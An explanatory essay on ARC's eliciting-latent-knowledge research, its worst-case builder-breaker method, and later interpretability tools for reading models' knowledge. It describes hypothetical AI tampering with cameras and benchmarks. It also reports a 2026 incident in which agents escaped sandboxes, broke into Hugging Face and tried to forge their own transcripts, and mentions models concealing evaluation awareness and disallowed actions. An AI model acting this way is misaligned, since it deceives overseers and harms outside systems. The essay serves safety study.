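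Suppose the list contains two rules, "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", and the sequence has 10,000 digits. A well-known algorithm keeps a weight for each rule, lowers the weight whenever the rule is wrong, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable setting, it averages fewer than 60 more mistakes than the better rule on any sequence. If the digits have no pattern, the algorithm gets about half of them wrong, but so do both rules, so its regret is small. If nearly all the digits are 1, the algorithm has to learn this quickly to meet the guarantee.

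Christiano hoped that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" would be a similarly sensible goal in the worst case, but said it remained to be seen whether anyone could achieve it. He also conceded that low regret in the worst case is less useful than solving an existing problem and trying the same thing again tomorrow. His reply refutes the general form of Steinhardt's objection, because worst-case goals can be achievable in machine learning, but it gives no particular reason to think his own goal is achievable.

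The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out his goal either, because they cover every logically possible sequence, including random ones and ones contrived to fool the algorithm. As AISafety.info points out, AI only has to work in our universe, which has a great deal of structure. ARC similarly excludes implausible worlds. But Steinhardt also argued that researchers who assume the worst about only part of the environment have many parts to choose from, and that the resulting problem is usually much harder than working with the data they already have. He had once designed a method that made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. He said the assumptions were not really reasonable and the method was far too brittle in practice. He expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible too, and was more hopeful that assumptions grounded in experiments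 would continue to hold as AI reached human-level general abilities.

### Three attempts to improve the training data

ARC's first method failed because people labeled the training examples by watching the video, so a reporter could get a perfect score by predicting what those people would say. The next three methods change who labels the examples and what that person knows. In each round, the builder looks for examples that an honest reporter would get right and a dishonest one would get wrong.

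In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a trick around 9. An observer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

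The breaker responds with a better human simulator. This reporter still reasons only with human concepts, but as thoroughly as it can. It will miss the operator's trick only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The training examples therefore no longer favor honesty. Later, a more capable AI might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator would have no concept for what happened and would report that all was well.

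**AI-assisted science.** The builder now tries to give people the missing concepts. AI assistants help people run experiments, consider new hypotheses and understand the results, and the better-informed operator then labels the examples. Training such assistants safely is itself hard. ARC had several proposals in mind, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Instead of examining these proposals here, ARC assumed that they worked perfectly and looked for a failure that would remain.

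The breaker replies that gradient descent may be more efficient than science at discovering things. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system could easily cost much more to train. If so, people can't catch up with the predictor on a budget close to its training cost. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people could acquire on that budget would look honest in training but still miss tampering that depended on anything beyond those concepts.

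This counterexample depends on the competitiveness requirement. With an unlimited budget, people might learn whatever the predictor knows, and the breaker would need another counterexample. It also depends on the breaker being allowed to assume the worst. ARC acknowledged that a builder might show that groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent can, but it didn't see how to do that when the breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact.

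**Imitative generalization.** If gradient descent finds better models of the world than science does, people could use it to improve their own. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal to search over possible changes to the way people understand the world. For each change, a trained model works out what people would predict if they adopted it, and the search looks for the change that lets them predict best. In simplified form, it looks for the change z with the highest value of

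log P(z) + log P(data | z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the change to begin with, and P(data | z) is how well they predict the data after adopting it. A person who has adopted the winning change operates the vault and labels the examples. The builder hopes that this person will know about transistors and will still know what a diamond is.

In the breaker's scenario, the winning change discards familiar concepts. The best model for predicting the video may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the next frame very well but have no idea how to use the model to tell whether a robbery had taken place.

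ARC thought the problem might still be solvable. It imagined that aliens simulating our universe gave us the program. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running program to study, we might find how it corresponds to everyday objects in a few years and recognize that correspondence as obviously right. However, ARC wanted a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model. Without one, they would have an excellent predictor but not know how to get honest answers from it, which was the original problem.

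### A counterexample that was impossible

Christiano's story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom also concerned imitative generalization, and the formula above shows why the method would fail in that story. Suppose somebody adds some facts to the atomic model about how atoms make up people and diamonds, and people would give these facts a combined probability of one in a thousand. The first term falls by about 7, but the second stays the same because the atomic model already accounts for every pixel, so the search will leave those facts out.

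The story turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, but this helped the builder only briefly. Christiano repaired the story by having the AI reason more roughly, though still with unfamiliar concepts, and the same calculation applies to that version.

The breaker can therefore be wrong, and adding detail to the story can expose the error without any experiment. Christiano found this error with only "a little bit of inspection", but it was unusually easy to catch because it broke a rule of logic that holds for every computer. A story that rests on a false belief about what gradient descent tends to learn might seem consistent however much detail people added. Christiano recognized that further work might reveal more contradictions, including contradictions with what people know about machine learning.

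One commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about, then send the AI back to search for another model. This would work if the search could find a model that people understood and that predicted as well as the first. If every model people understood predicted worse, the method would be safe but uncompetitive, and Christiano would reject it for that reason.

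### Penalties that favor honesty

After changing the data, ARC kept the data fixed and tried to make dishonesty expensive. If two reporters answer every training question equally well, a penalty for some other feature can decide which one training produces. ARC considered five such penalties:

| What the builder penalizes | Why honesty should win | The breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of a person, while a translator only needs to locate each concept in the predictor | The model of a person has a fixed size, but the predictor can grow until translating it is more complicated |
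| Computing time | A human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning, while a translator looks up a result | The questions used in training may require only easy human reasoning |
| Use of results that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | It may become clear that people will be fooled before it becomes clear whether the theft will happen |
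| Working with many different predictors | A translator works like a dictionary for one predictor, while a human simulator only needs the video | A dishonest reporter can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | A human simulator treats each situation separately, so its stories may not fit together | A dishonest reporter can work out which checks people will apply and pass them |

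In the third counterexample, a very competent robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may still change his mind about stealing it. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer at this point. The penalty favors this reporter because it finishes sooner than an honest one.

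These counterexamples are weaker than those in the earlier rounds. ARC said the one against penalizing computing time left much more hope, because someone might still devise training questions that take less computation to answer honestly than by simulating a person. It called the argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some check would give honesty a large advantage. Under its rule, ARC still rejects a method with a plausible failure, but the breaker had begun to rely on what might be true of particular training questions.

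### What a search for the worst case can miss

The Alignment Research Center accepts the risk of missing strategies that would work on realistic models so that it can examine many ideas quickly. In computer science, worst-case analysis can badly underrate methods that work well in practice. For example, a computer keeps a few blocks of data in fast memory and must discard one when it needs room. Discarding the block that has gone unused for longest works well, because programs tend to return to data they used recently. But for any fixed rule, there is a sequence of requests in which the program always needs a block the computer has just discarded. Roughgarden notes that all such rules therefore look equally terrible in the worst case, so comparing them this way gives no reason to prefer the one that works well.

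Training neural networks is an even closer example. It usually means searching for the lowest point of a function with many separate dips, and theorists used to write off such problems as intractable. Gradient descent often solves them anyway. The networks also have enough adjustable numbers to memorize their training examples, yet they do surprisingly well on new ones. Roughgarden thinks the explanation probably lies in special properties of real data and of the training algorithm. Whether training tends to produce an honest reporter could depend on the same kind of properties. ARC can learn little about them from its simple cases, because a builder loses the round if they can't show which of two equally accurate reporters training will find.

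Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the related objection that the builder-breaker game encourages researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as real, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that first learns by imitating people and then receives a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. A breaker will point out that the AI might come to care about the reward signal and manipulate it, since the rewards are as consistent with that goal as with an interest in diamonds.

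Turner guessed that such an AI would not begin with a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards might strengthen an interest in diamonds before any interest in the reward signal developed. He wasn't sure, but he thought experiments could greatly reduce the uncertainty. In his experience, people who played the game instead tended to conclude that simple reward training wouldn't work, and then designed something complicated. He wanted them to ask under what conditions it would work.

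Abram Demski, who had written in favor of the game, replied that nothing in it should create this bias. The builder can make Turner's argument, and if an assumption can be tested, the builder's next move can be to test it. Turner accepted that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it. Demski admitted that he was himself biased against such experiments because he doubted that observations of today's systems would apply to much more capable ones. He compared relying on such observations to trying to learn what lies beyond the next hill by examining only the near side.

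Demski's defense works better for his own version of the game, in which builders can argue about probabilities, than for ARC's. Under ARC's rules, Turner has to show that the alternative to the AI caring about diamonds is implausible, not just that the AI will probably come to care about them. An experiment on a small model is unlikely to show that for a large one. The pressure toward complicated methods that Turner noticed therefore comes at least partly from ARC's standard, even when people play the game well.

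ARC's main reply to complaints that its toy cases are unrealistic is that it doesn't expect the added messiness of real models to make honesty easier. Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that he had not seen any alignment method that worked because a model was complicated. A large, messy model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, such as a neuron whose behavior people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. He also expected powerful models to use some of the same steps as simple ones, including logical deduction and updating probabilities on evidence. A method that can't handle those steps in isolation would therefore probably fail when they appear among others.

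This is a good answer to someone who hopes that complexity will help. It is only a partial answer to Turner, because his hope rests on the order in which training builds up a model's interests, and a finished Bayes net has no such history. It also doesn't rule out a method that works for long enough. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that fails once a predictor's Bayes net has a billion parameters might last until a messy real model has a trillion, since most of the real model's parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model of the world. ARC would reject the method either way, but the extra factor of a thousand might be very useful to people who plan to use moderately capable AI to help solve the rest of the problem.

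In an emergency, ARC would still use some proposals that fail its worst-case standard, though it doesn't count them as solutions. In its 2021 report, ARC said that if somebody handed it a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, it would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. ARC thought it plausible that this would work for straightforward cases, but expected it would almost certainly fail for models large enough to do their own learning or planning.

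### Fast rejection and slow discovery

The main part of ARC's 2021 report considers the original training method, three that change the training data, and five that add penalties, and it finds a counterexample to each of the nine. To test even one by experiment, researchers would need a predictor that had learned something its overseers didn't know, and a way to check whether the reporter's answers about it were true. ARC claims that working on paper is faster and offers no measurements, but the claim is hard to doubt when the aim is to reject methods. The breaker also first looks for a counterexample to a whole family of methods, and asks the builder for details only if that fails, so one counterexample can save a great deal of work.

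The best evidence that this approach might lead to a solution sooner comes from the study of algorithms. Roughgarden finds that worst-case analysis has a mixed record in predicting performance and choosing between algorithms, but he praises it as a way to organize brainstorming. He writes that for more than half a century, researchers trying to improve worst-case performance have come up with thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice. ARC similarly argues that aiming for a more ambitious goal greatly narrows the search, provided that there is some way to win. ARC's own rounds narrowed the search in this way, since the builder learned from each counterexample what the next method had to do.

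ARC can't end its search the way algorithm designers can, by proving that a new method works. If Steinhardt is right that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, rejecting proposals faster only brings researchers to that conclusion sooner. Christiano would count a clear explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case as a second kind of success, but a developer who had to train a model the following year would still need a method.

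In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on in parallel. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm on paper, he expected that making it work in practice would take orders of magnitude more effort than the theory had.

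## Starting before capable systems exist

Researchers can't run experiments on an AI system until it has been built, and ARC feared that by then it might be too late to start. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that an alignment method that works for AI of about human ability may break down soon after AI passes that level. For example, checking an AI's work for tricks keeps it honest while the people checking are at least as clever as the AI in the areas that matter, but this may stop working very quickly once they are not. They may get no clear warning, because a weaker AI can't show them how a stronger one would fool them. If AI is also improving fast, they will have little time to find another method.

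ARC's imaginary SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond, shows why ARC didn't want to rely on stopgaps. The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another, making it harder for the AI to tamper with them all. ARC thought this was sensible, but nobody could say in advance how long it would work, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI. ARC wanted a method that didn't depend on what the AI had learned. People could design such a method before the AI existed and have it ready when the old precautions failed.

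Before ARC set this kind of requirement, Taylor (2016) held in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that solutions must also apply to systems much more capable than those of the day. Taylor considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it would fail once the system discovered a certain fact or thought of a certain strategy. Taylor cites Christiano's earlier writing on this point, so the two did not arrive at it independently.

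### The cost of not knowing the details

Christiano had already made a more general case for starting early in November 2016. He focused on what he called "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly what people can and that developers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He expected them to use neural networks and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it collects more of some numerical reward. The alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on the choice of network design or training algorithm, so he thought that not knowing these details was no great obstacle.

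He also put a limit on how much this ignorance could reduce researchers' productivity. Suppose four network designs are possible, each needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has a 40 percent chance of winning. Researchers who put all their effort into that design have a 40 percent chance of doing useful work. Knowing the winner in advance would raise that chance to 100 percent, making their effort 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive. In general, the factor is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. Work on one design would usually help a little with the others, so the actual loss would be smaller.

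This limit is reassuring only if p is fairly large. With a thousand equally likely designs, the factor would be 1,000, and the formula doesn't cover designs that nobody has imagined. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI excludes such designs. The formula also leaves out what researchers learn by working with a real system. Christiano considered this separately, and guessed that having the AI might make researchers several times more efficient but wouldn't turn a baffling problem into one they understood.

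Some experiments can also start early. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* that testing whether models can do a particular task is unusually easy, because if the models of 2021 can do it, later ones probably can too. Showing that models can't do something, such as deceive an expert, is much harder, because the result may be out of date a year later. Early experiments therefore help least with methods that are safe only because the AI isn't clever enough to defeat them, which are the methods that worried ARC most.

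### How the 2016 picture held up

To illustrate the danger, Christiano imagined an organization run by an AI that maximizes profit. It might outcompete human firms at selling ordinary goods, and also at influencing governments and extorting people. Its shareholders might benefit, but only while they controlled its hardware and reward signal. He wrote this before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He already thought it plausible that a large network could reproduce fast human thinking, and that developers could reach human-level ability by adding simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and training the whole system with reinforcement learning. When he returned to ARC in August 2026, he thought this was a good description of 2026. He suspected that even less would change between then and broadly superhuman AI.

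Christiano was assessing his own work here, and most of what he got right concerns how developers build AI rather than how it goes wrong. In 2016 he gave prosaic AGI a chance of more than 10 percent, without predicting that it would happen, and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research anyway. The argument for starting early didn't need a confident forecast, and anyone who took his advice spent the next ten years thinking about the right kind of system.

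Christiano was less definite about what an AI would want after such training. In a later exchange, Alex Turner objected that reward changes how an AI thinks and doesn't have to become its goal. Christiano agreed that training can produce an AI that collects a lot of reward without trying to. In 2026 he still considered it unclear whether scaling up current training would make models robustly seek reward, and he thought some of the alternatives were even worse. His 2016 writing left open whether to expect an AI that cheats for its score or one with larger ambitions.

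Others had similar worries. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) listed five practical research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano co-wrote the paper with researchers at Google Brain and Stanford, who did not need a worst-case standard to see the problem.

### Failure stories and real incidents

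Christiano's 2021 failure stories were more specific. He suggested several possible details for the story about fake video. An AI asked to design a computing cluster might corrupt the benchmarks developers use to estimate the cluster's performance. It might set up files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, or send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker.

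In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of agents took part, and they were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

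Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents had extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

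This is the closest match to the tampered cameras. In both cases, an AI interferes with the record it expects people to judge it by, to get a better score. The break-in also resembles Christiano's story about corrupted benchmarks, though his AI was supposed to be designing a cluster, and here the evaluation was itself a test of hacking.

The differences are large, however. In ARC's hard case, the tampering is so good that people can't discover it by looking, whereas these agents discussed their plans in ordinary language that investigators could read. OpenAI said that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. ARC was also imagining a single AI that compares predicted videos and picks the plan with the best one, while this incident involved many language models that left one another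 messages. An investigation is unlikely to turn up a clean example of ARC's hard case, since perfect tampering would leave nothing for investigators to find.

Awareness of being evaluated is a looser match for one of ARC's counterexamples, in which a model passes consistency checks dishonestly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from a pre-release examination of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model would need to recognize tests to pass the checks dishonestly, but recognizing a test isn't dishonest, and a model that does so may still behave as it would anywhere else.

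Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have also tried to cover up disallowed actions. Christiano worried most about this kind of deception, and he wasn't alone. The reader who told him in 2021 that egregious misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything was more pessimistic than he was, and would have been less surprised by the events of 2026.

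Christiano deserves some credit for the stories, but less than he would for a forecast, because a worst-case researcher can write down a dozen plausible failures without saying how likely any of them is, and some will probably happen. He did say the story about fake video was pretty likely to happen eventually, though it might take a long time. So far, the incidents support a general worry that many people shared about AI that games its evaluations, but they don't show that the search for counterexamples revealed a danger others had missed.

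### Asking a model what it knows

ARC's 2021 report contains a more distinctive idea, the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator. Language models are now capable enough for researchers to experiment with reporters of this general kind, and by 2025 researchers were training AI systems to describe another model's internal activity in words.

This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which a network computes as it processes text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about these activations. The researchers run the target model on some text and save its activations from one layer. They then write the oracle a prompt containing a question, the layer number, and a placeholder for each saved activation. As the oracle reads each placeholder, they add the corresponding saved activation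 to the oracle's own, because replacing the oracle's own made the activations grow far too large.

Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know. It learns to classify texts, predict the words that came before or after the activations it sees, and answer questions about the instructions given to the target model. The researchers then test it on facts absent from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that these oracles could recover secrets that researchers had trained into the target model but that never appeared in its conversations.

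This is close to ARC's first method, which trained a reporter on easy questions and relied on it to stay honest on harder ones. With the oracles, this kind of generalization happens at least some of the time. ARC never denied this, and a researcher using an average-case standard would consider it good news.

ARC's objection that a human simulator could do equally well in training is useful too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites a finding that an AI can solve existing benchmarks for these tools from the conversation transcript alone. The tools often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. An oracle could therefore get a good score by reading the conversation and making a sensible guess, much as the human simulator gets a good score by watching the video. The faults differ slightly, because the human simulator gives people's beliefs and the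 oracle gives its own. But neither test distinguishes a reporter that reads the model's knowledge from one that ignores it. A fair test needs facts that the target model knows but the transcript doesn't reveal.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can also acquire blind spots for particular concepts after further training. The researchers distinguish between what the activations contain and what the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention theft is weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about theft.

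### Translating activity into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Each has two parts that start as copies of the target model. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns that text back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the two parts together to make ĥ as close to h as possible. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, so the score falls.

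Anthropic's method closely resembles a proposal from entrants to ARC's 2022 contest, who suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI. ARC's steganography counterexample also applies to Anthropic's method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being readable or faithful.

The explanations were still informative, and they became more so during training in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. They revealed facts such as a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. The researchers used independent methods to check their case studies, including the one on unspoken awareness of evaluation. They also built a test in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the alternatives, and they could succeed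 even without seeing the data used to misalign the model. ARC would reject this method on theoretical grounds because the text could be misleading. That is compatible with Anthropic finding it useful in practice, since Anthropic's experiments measure how much it helps with present models.

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model without training a second model to describe it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Researchers build the map by measuring how small changes at that layer would affect the output and averaging the results over many positions in the text. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate map to each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. In their tests,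 the combined map more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, to detect harmful text. Neurons chosen for the text that activates them generally did this better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a real example of the gap that concerned ARC, between what a model represents internally and what its answers reveal.

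Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, so it takes little enough compute to run while the model works.

None of these tools helped explain the July break-in. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. The tools might not have helped much anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length, as these agents did.

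By December 2026, Anthropic was using some of this work in production. Lindsey reports that translating models' internal activity into text is proving tractable and that the company runs monitors based on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic wants them partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

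### What the early start contributed

The newer tools address the question that ARC posed in 2021 and sometimes use methods that ARC had considered, but this doesn't prove that they came from ARC's work, because asking a model what it is thinking is an obvious idea. Their most visible origins are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. For instance, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites several earlier tools that make language models describe activations, along with work on auditing models for hidden objectives. People in that field may well have read ARC's report, and some may have drawn on it, but they didn't get a finished method from ARC's game, because every method in the 2021 report had failed.

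It is harder to say whether the early start saved anyone time. ARC's work could have, because anyone who designs a benchmark for oracles with the human simulator in mind will ask at once whether an AI could pass it by reading the transcript. Yet researchers still built benchmarks with this weakness, and others exposed it only afterward. Much of the recent progress also could not have come sooner. The two parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of a capable language model, so nobody could have tried the method in 2016.

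Interpretability researchers have moved toward problems they can test now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to solving practical problems directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a member of the team cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic's team also now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

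Christiano's view has shifted too. In August 2026, he wrote that his 2016 argument had put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He attributed this partly to what he had set out to write about, but also thought he had underrated scientific understanding at the time. He now believes it should be the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods. This weakens the original case for starting early, because people can design a method for a neural network that doesn't exist yet but can learn much less about how it behaves.

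He still thinks some of the work can't wait. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then gain some months or years, but they would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems could help with the research, but they might produce shallow ideas that only look good, and people might struggle to tell which ones to trust. He would rather do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

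Christiano wouldn't count on people learning what to fix by seeing how their methods fail. He thinks no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that hacks into Hugging Face for a reward to one that would try to take over the US government, so people would learn little from the smaller incident about how to prevent the larger one. The July break-in partly supports his view, because a reader of his 2021 essay would have recognized the pattern. But researchers can at least learn from incidents what to look for, as Goodfire's probes suggest. Christiano's answer is that developers can find a problem without knowing how to remove it, and that if they simply penalize the bad behavior they see, they may end up with a model that tries harder not to be caught.

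## Combining solutions that hold for every input

A solution to ELK would be only one part of a safe AI system. People would still have to decide which outcomes to reward, and the AI would have to keep pursuing those outcomes after training. Researchers who solve these problems separately need some assurance that the solutions will work together, which worst-case solutions seem to offer.

Suppose component A's output is component B's input. If B is correct on every input of a certain kind, and A produces only inputs of that kind, then B is correct on everything it gets from A. Nobody has to know how A works or how often it produces each input. Another team could replace A with any component that also produces only inputs of that kind, and nobody would have to check B again.

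A low average error rate offers less protection, because it applies to one distribution of inputs and A may supply another. If A makes no input more than c times as likely as in the original distribution, B's error rate can grow at most c times. With c = 10, an error rate of one in a million would become at most one in 100,000, which may be tolerable. But c can be very large when A searches for inputs that B rates highly.

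### Searching through a component's mistakes

Suppose B rates plans and wildly overrates one bad plan in a million. B is almost perfectly reliable on a plan drawn at random. But suppose A draws ten million plans from the same distribution and carries out the one B rates highest. On average, B will overrate ten of them, and the chance that it overrates none is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. If B rates the overrated plans above all the good ones, A will almost certainly carry out one of them.

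B is no worse than before, and A drew its plans from the distribution on which B did well. But picking one plan out of ten million can make a particular plan up to ten million times as likely as before. The upper limit on the error rate is then 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The example depends on the kind of mistakes B makes. If B only underrated plans, A would pass over the plans it misjudged, and a slightly overrated plan might not beat the best of the good ones. But A doesn't have to be hostile or know anything about B's weaknesses. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of finding an overrated plan is only about one in 1,000, so the danger comes from how many plans A searches, and that number is likely to grow as AI becomes more capable. ARC's SmartVault has the same weakness, since a faked video can beat every honest one.

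A better average could help, but only if it were much better. To keep the chance of an overrated plan among the ten million down to one in a million, B could overrate only about one plan in ten trillion. Testing a billion random plans could not confirm such a rate, because the test would probably show no failures even if the true rate were a thousand times too high. Jacob Hilton of ARC says in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that tiny probabilities matter mainly because they can rise a lot when the distribution changes. If B never overrates a bad plan, A will not find a bad plan that B overrates, however long it searches.

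### Small errors over many stages

Few components are exactly right, so a more realistic guarantee is that each one adds an error of at most e, whatever its input. In a chain of k such components, the total error is at most ke, as long as no component magnifies the errors it receives.

Suppose instead that each stage multiplies any earlier error by up to L. After one stage, the error is at most e. After two, it is at most Le + e, and after three, at most L²e + Le + e. For k stages, the sum is

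e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), when L is not 1.

The table shows this limit for e = 0.001.

| Number of stages | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 138 |

Magnifying errors by 10 percent at each stage makes little difference over ten stages, but over 100 it raises the limit on the total error from 0.1 to about 138. Each stage would have to be nearly 1,400 times as accurate to bring the limit back to 0.1. If each stage instead corrects a tenth of the error it receives, the total error never exceeds 0.01, however long the chain is.

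These are upper limits, and in practice some errors would probably cancel out, but a worst-case guarantee can't rely on that. It requires knowing how each component behaves when its input is slightly wrong, which can't be inferred from a guarantee that B is correct on every valid input.

### Subroutines and software contracts

Programmers rely on composition whenever they use a subroutine, a piece of code that does one job for many programs. Roughgarden's lecture notes *CS264* (2017) give the example of writing the default sorting routine for a new programming language. The programmer can't assume anything about the lists other people will sort, so a guarantee that covers every list is especially useful.

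MergeSort needs at most about 9,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, so a program that uses it to sort 1,000 such lists will make at most about 9 million comparisons, wherever the lists come from. If the program instead used the version of QuickSort that always takes the first item as its pivot, it would average about 11 million comparisons on lists in random order. But if another part of the program supplied lists that were already sorted, it would make 499.5 million.

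The worst case is a fair summary of how fast sorting algorithms run. Roughgarden points out that many of the algorithms students learn first are close to the fastest possible on every input, because any algorithm has to spend time reading its input. Their speed therefore can't vary much. For other algorithms, the worst case can be too pessimistic, and so can the bound for any program that uses them. A program that calls the simplex method inherits its exponential worst case, even if it runs quickly on every problem it is ever given.

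Jacob Steinhardt is wary of worst-case assumptions in alignment, but in *The Power of Noise* (2014) he defended worst-case analysis as good software design. He wanted programmers to build software from reusable components, each with a clear contract stating what it accepts and returns. It should also be possible to check whether an input satisfies the contract. This check is impossible if a component requires a particular distribution of inputs, since nobody can tell from a single input which distribution it came from. The requirement also spreads to the components that call it. If A calls B, B calls C, and C needs a certain distribution, then B will usually need a certain distribution from A.

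Some readers objected that nearly all software restricts its inputs, and that a component can declare any restrictions. Steinhardt agreed that a component can reasonably require its inputs to belong to a certain set. He was objecting to requirements on how often particular inputs occur, such as that 5 percent be 0000 and 7 percent be 0001. Programmers would have to meet these percentages across the whole program, so each use of the component would restrict how they could use it elsewhere.

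Guarantees that involve chance can still be combined. If QuickSort picks its pivots at random, its average running time grows like n log n on every list of n items, because the average is over its own random choices, not over the lists. The guarantee holds only if the component that supplies the lists can't predict those choices.

### Protocols that are secure only on their own

Cryptographers have found that even a guarantee against every attacker may no longer hold when protocols, which are sets of instructions for exchanging messages, are combined. They would like to analyze each protocol separately, because analyzing a whole system as one enormous protocol is impractical for large systems and impossible for the internet, where people will add new protocols after the analysis is finished.

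In *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, the cryptographer Ran Canetti gives three examples of protocols that are secure alone but not in combination. In one, two people use a secure protocol to agree on a secret key. Someone adds a rule to reply "yes" to any message that contains the correct key and "no" to any other. On its own, the new protocol is just as secure, because an attacker has practically no chance of guessing a long key.

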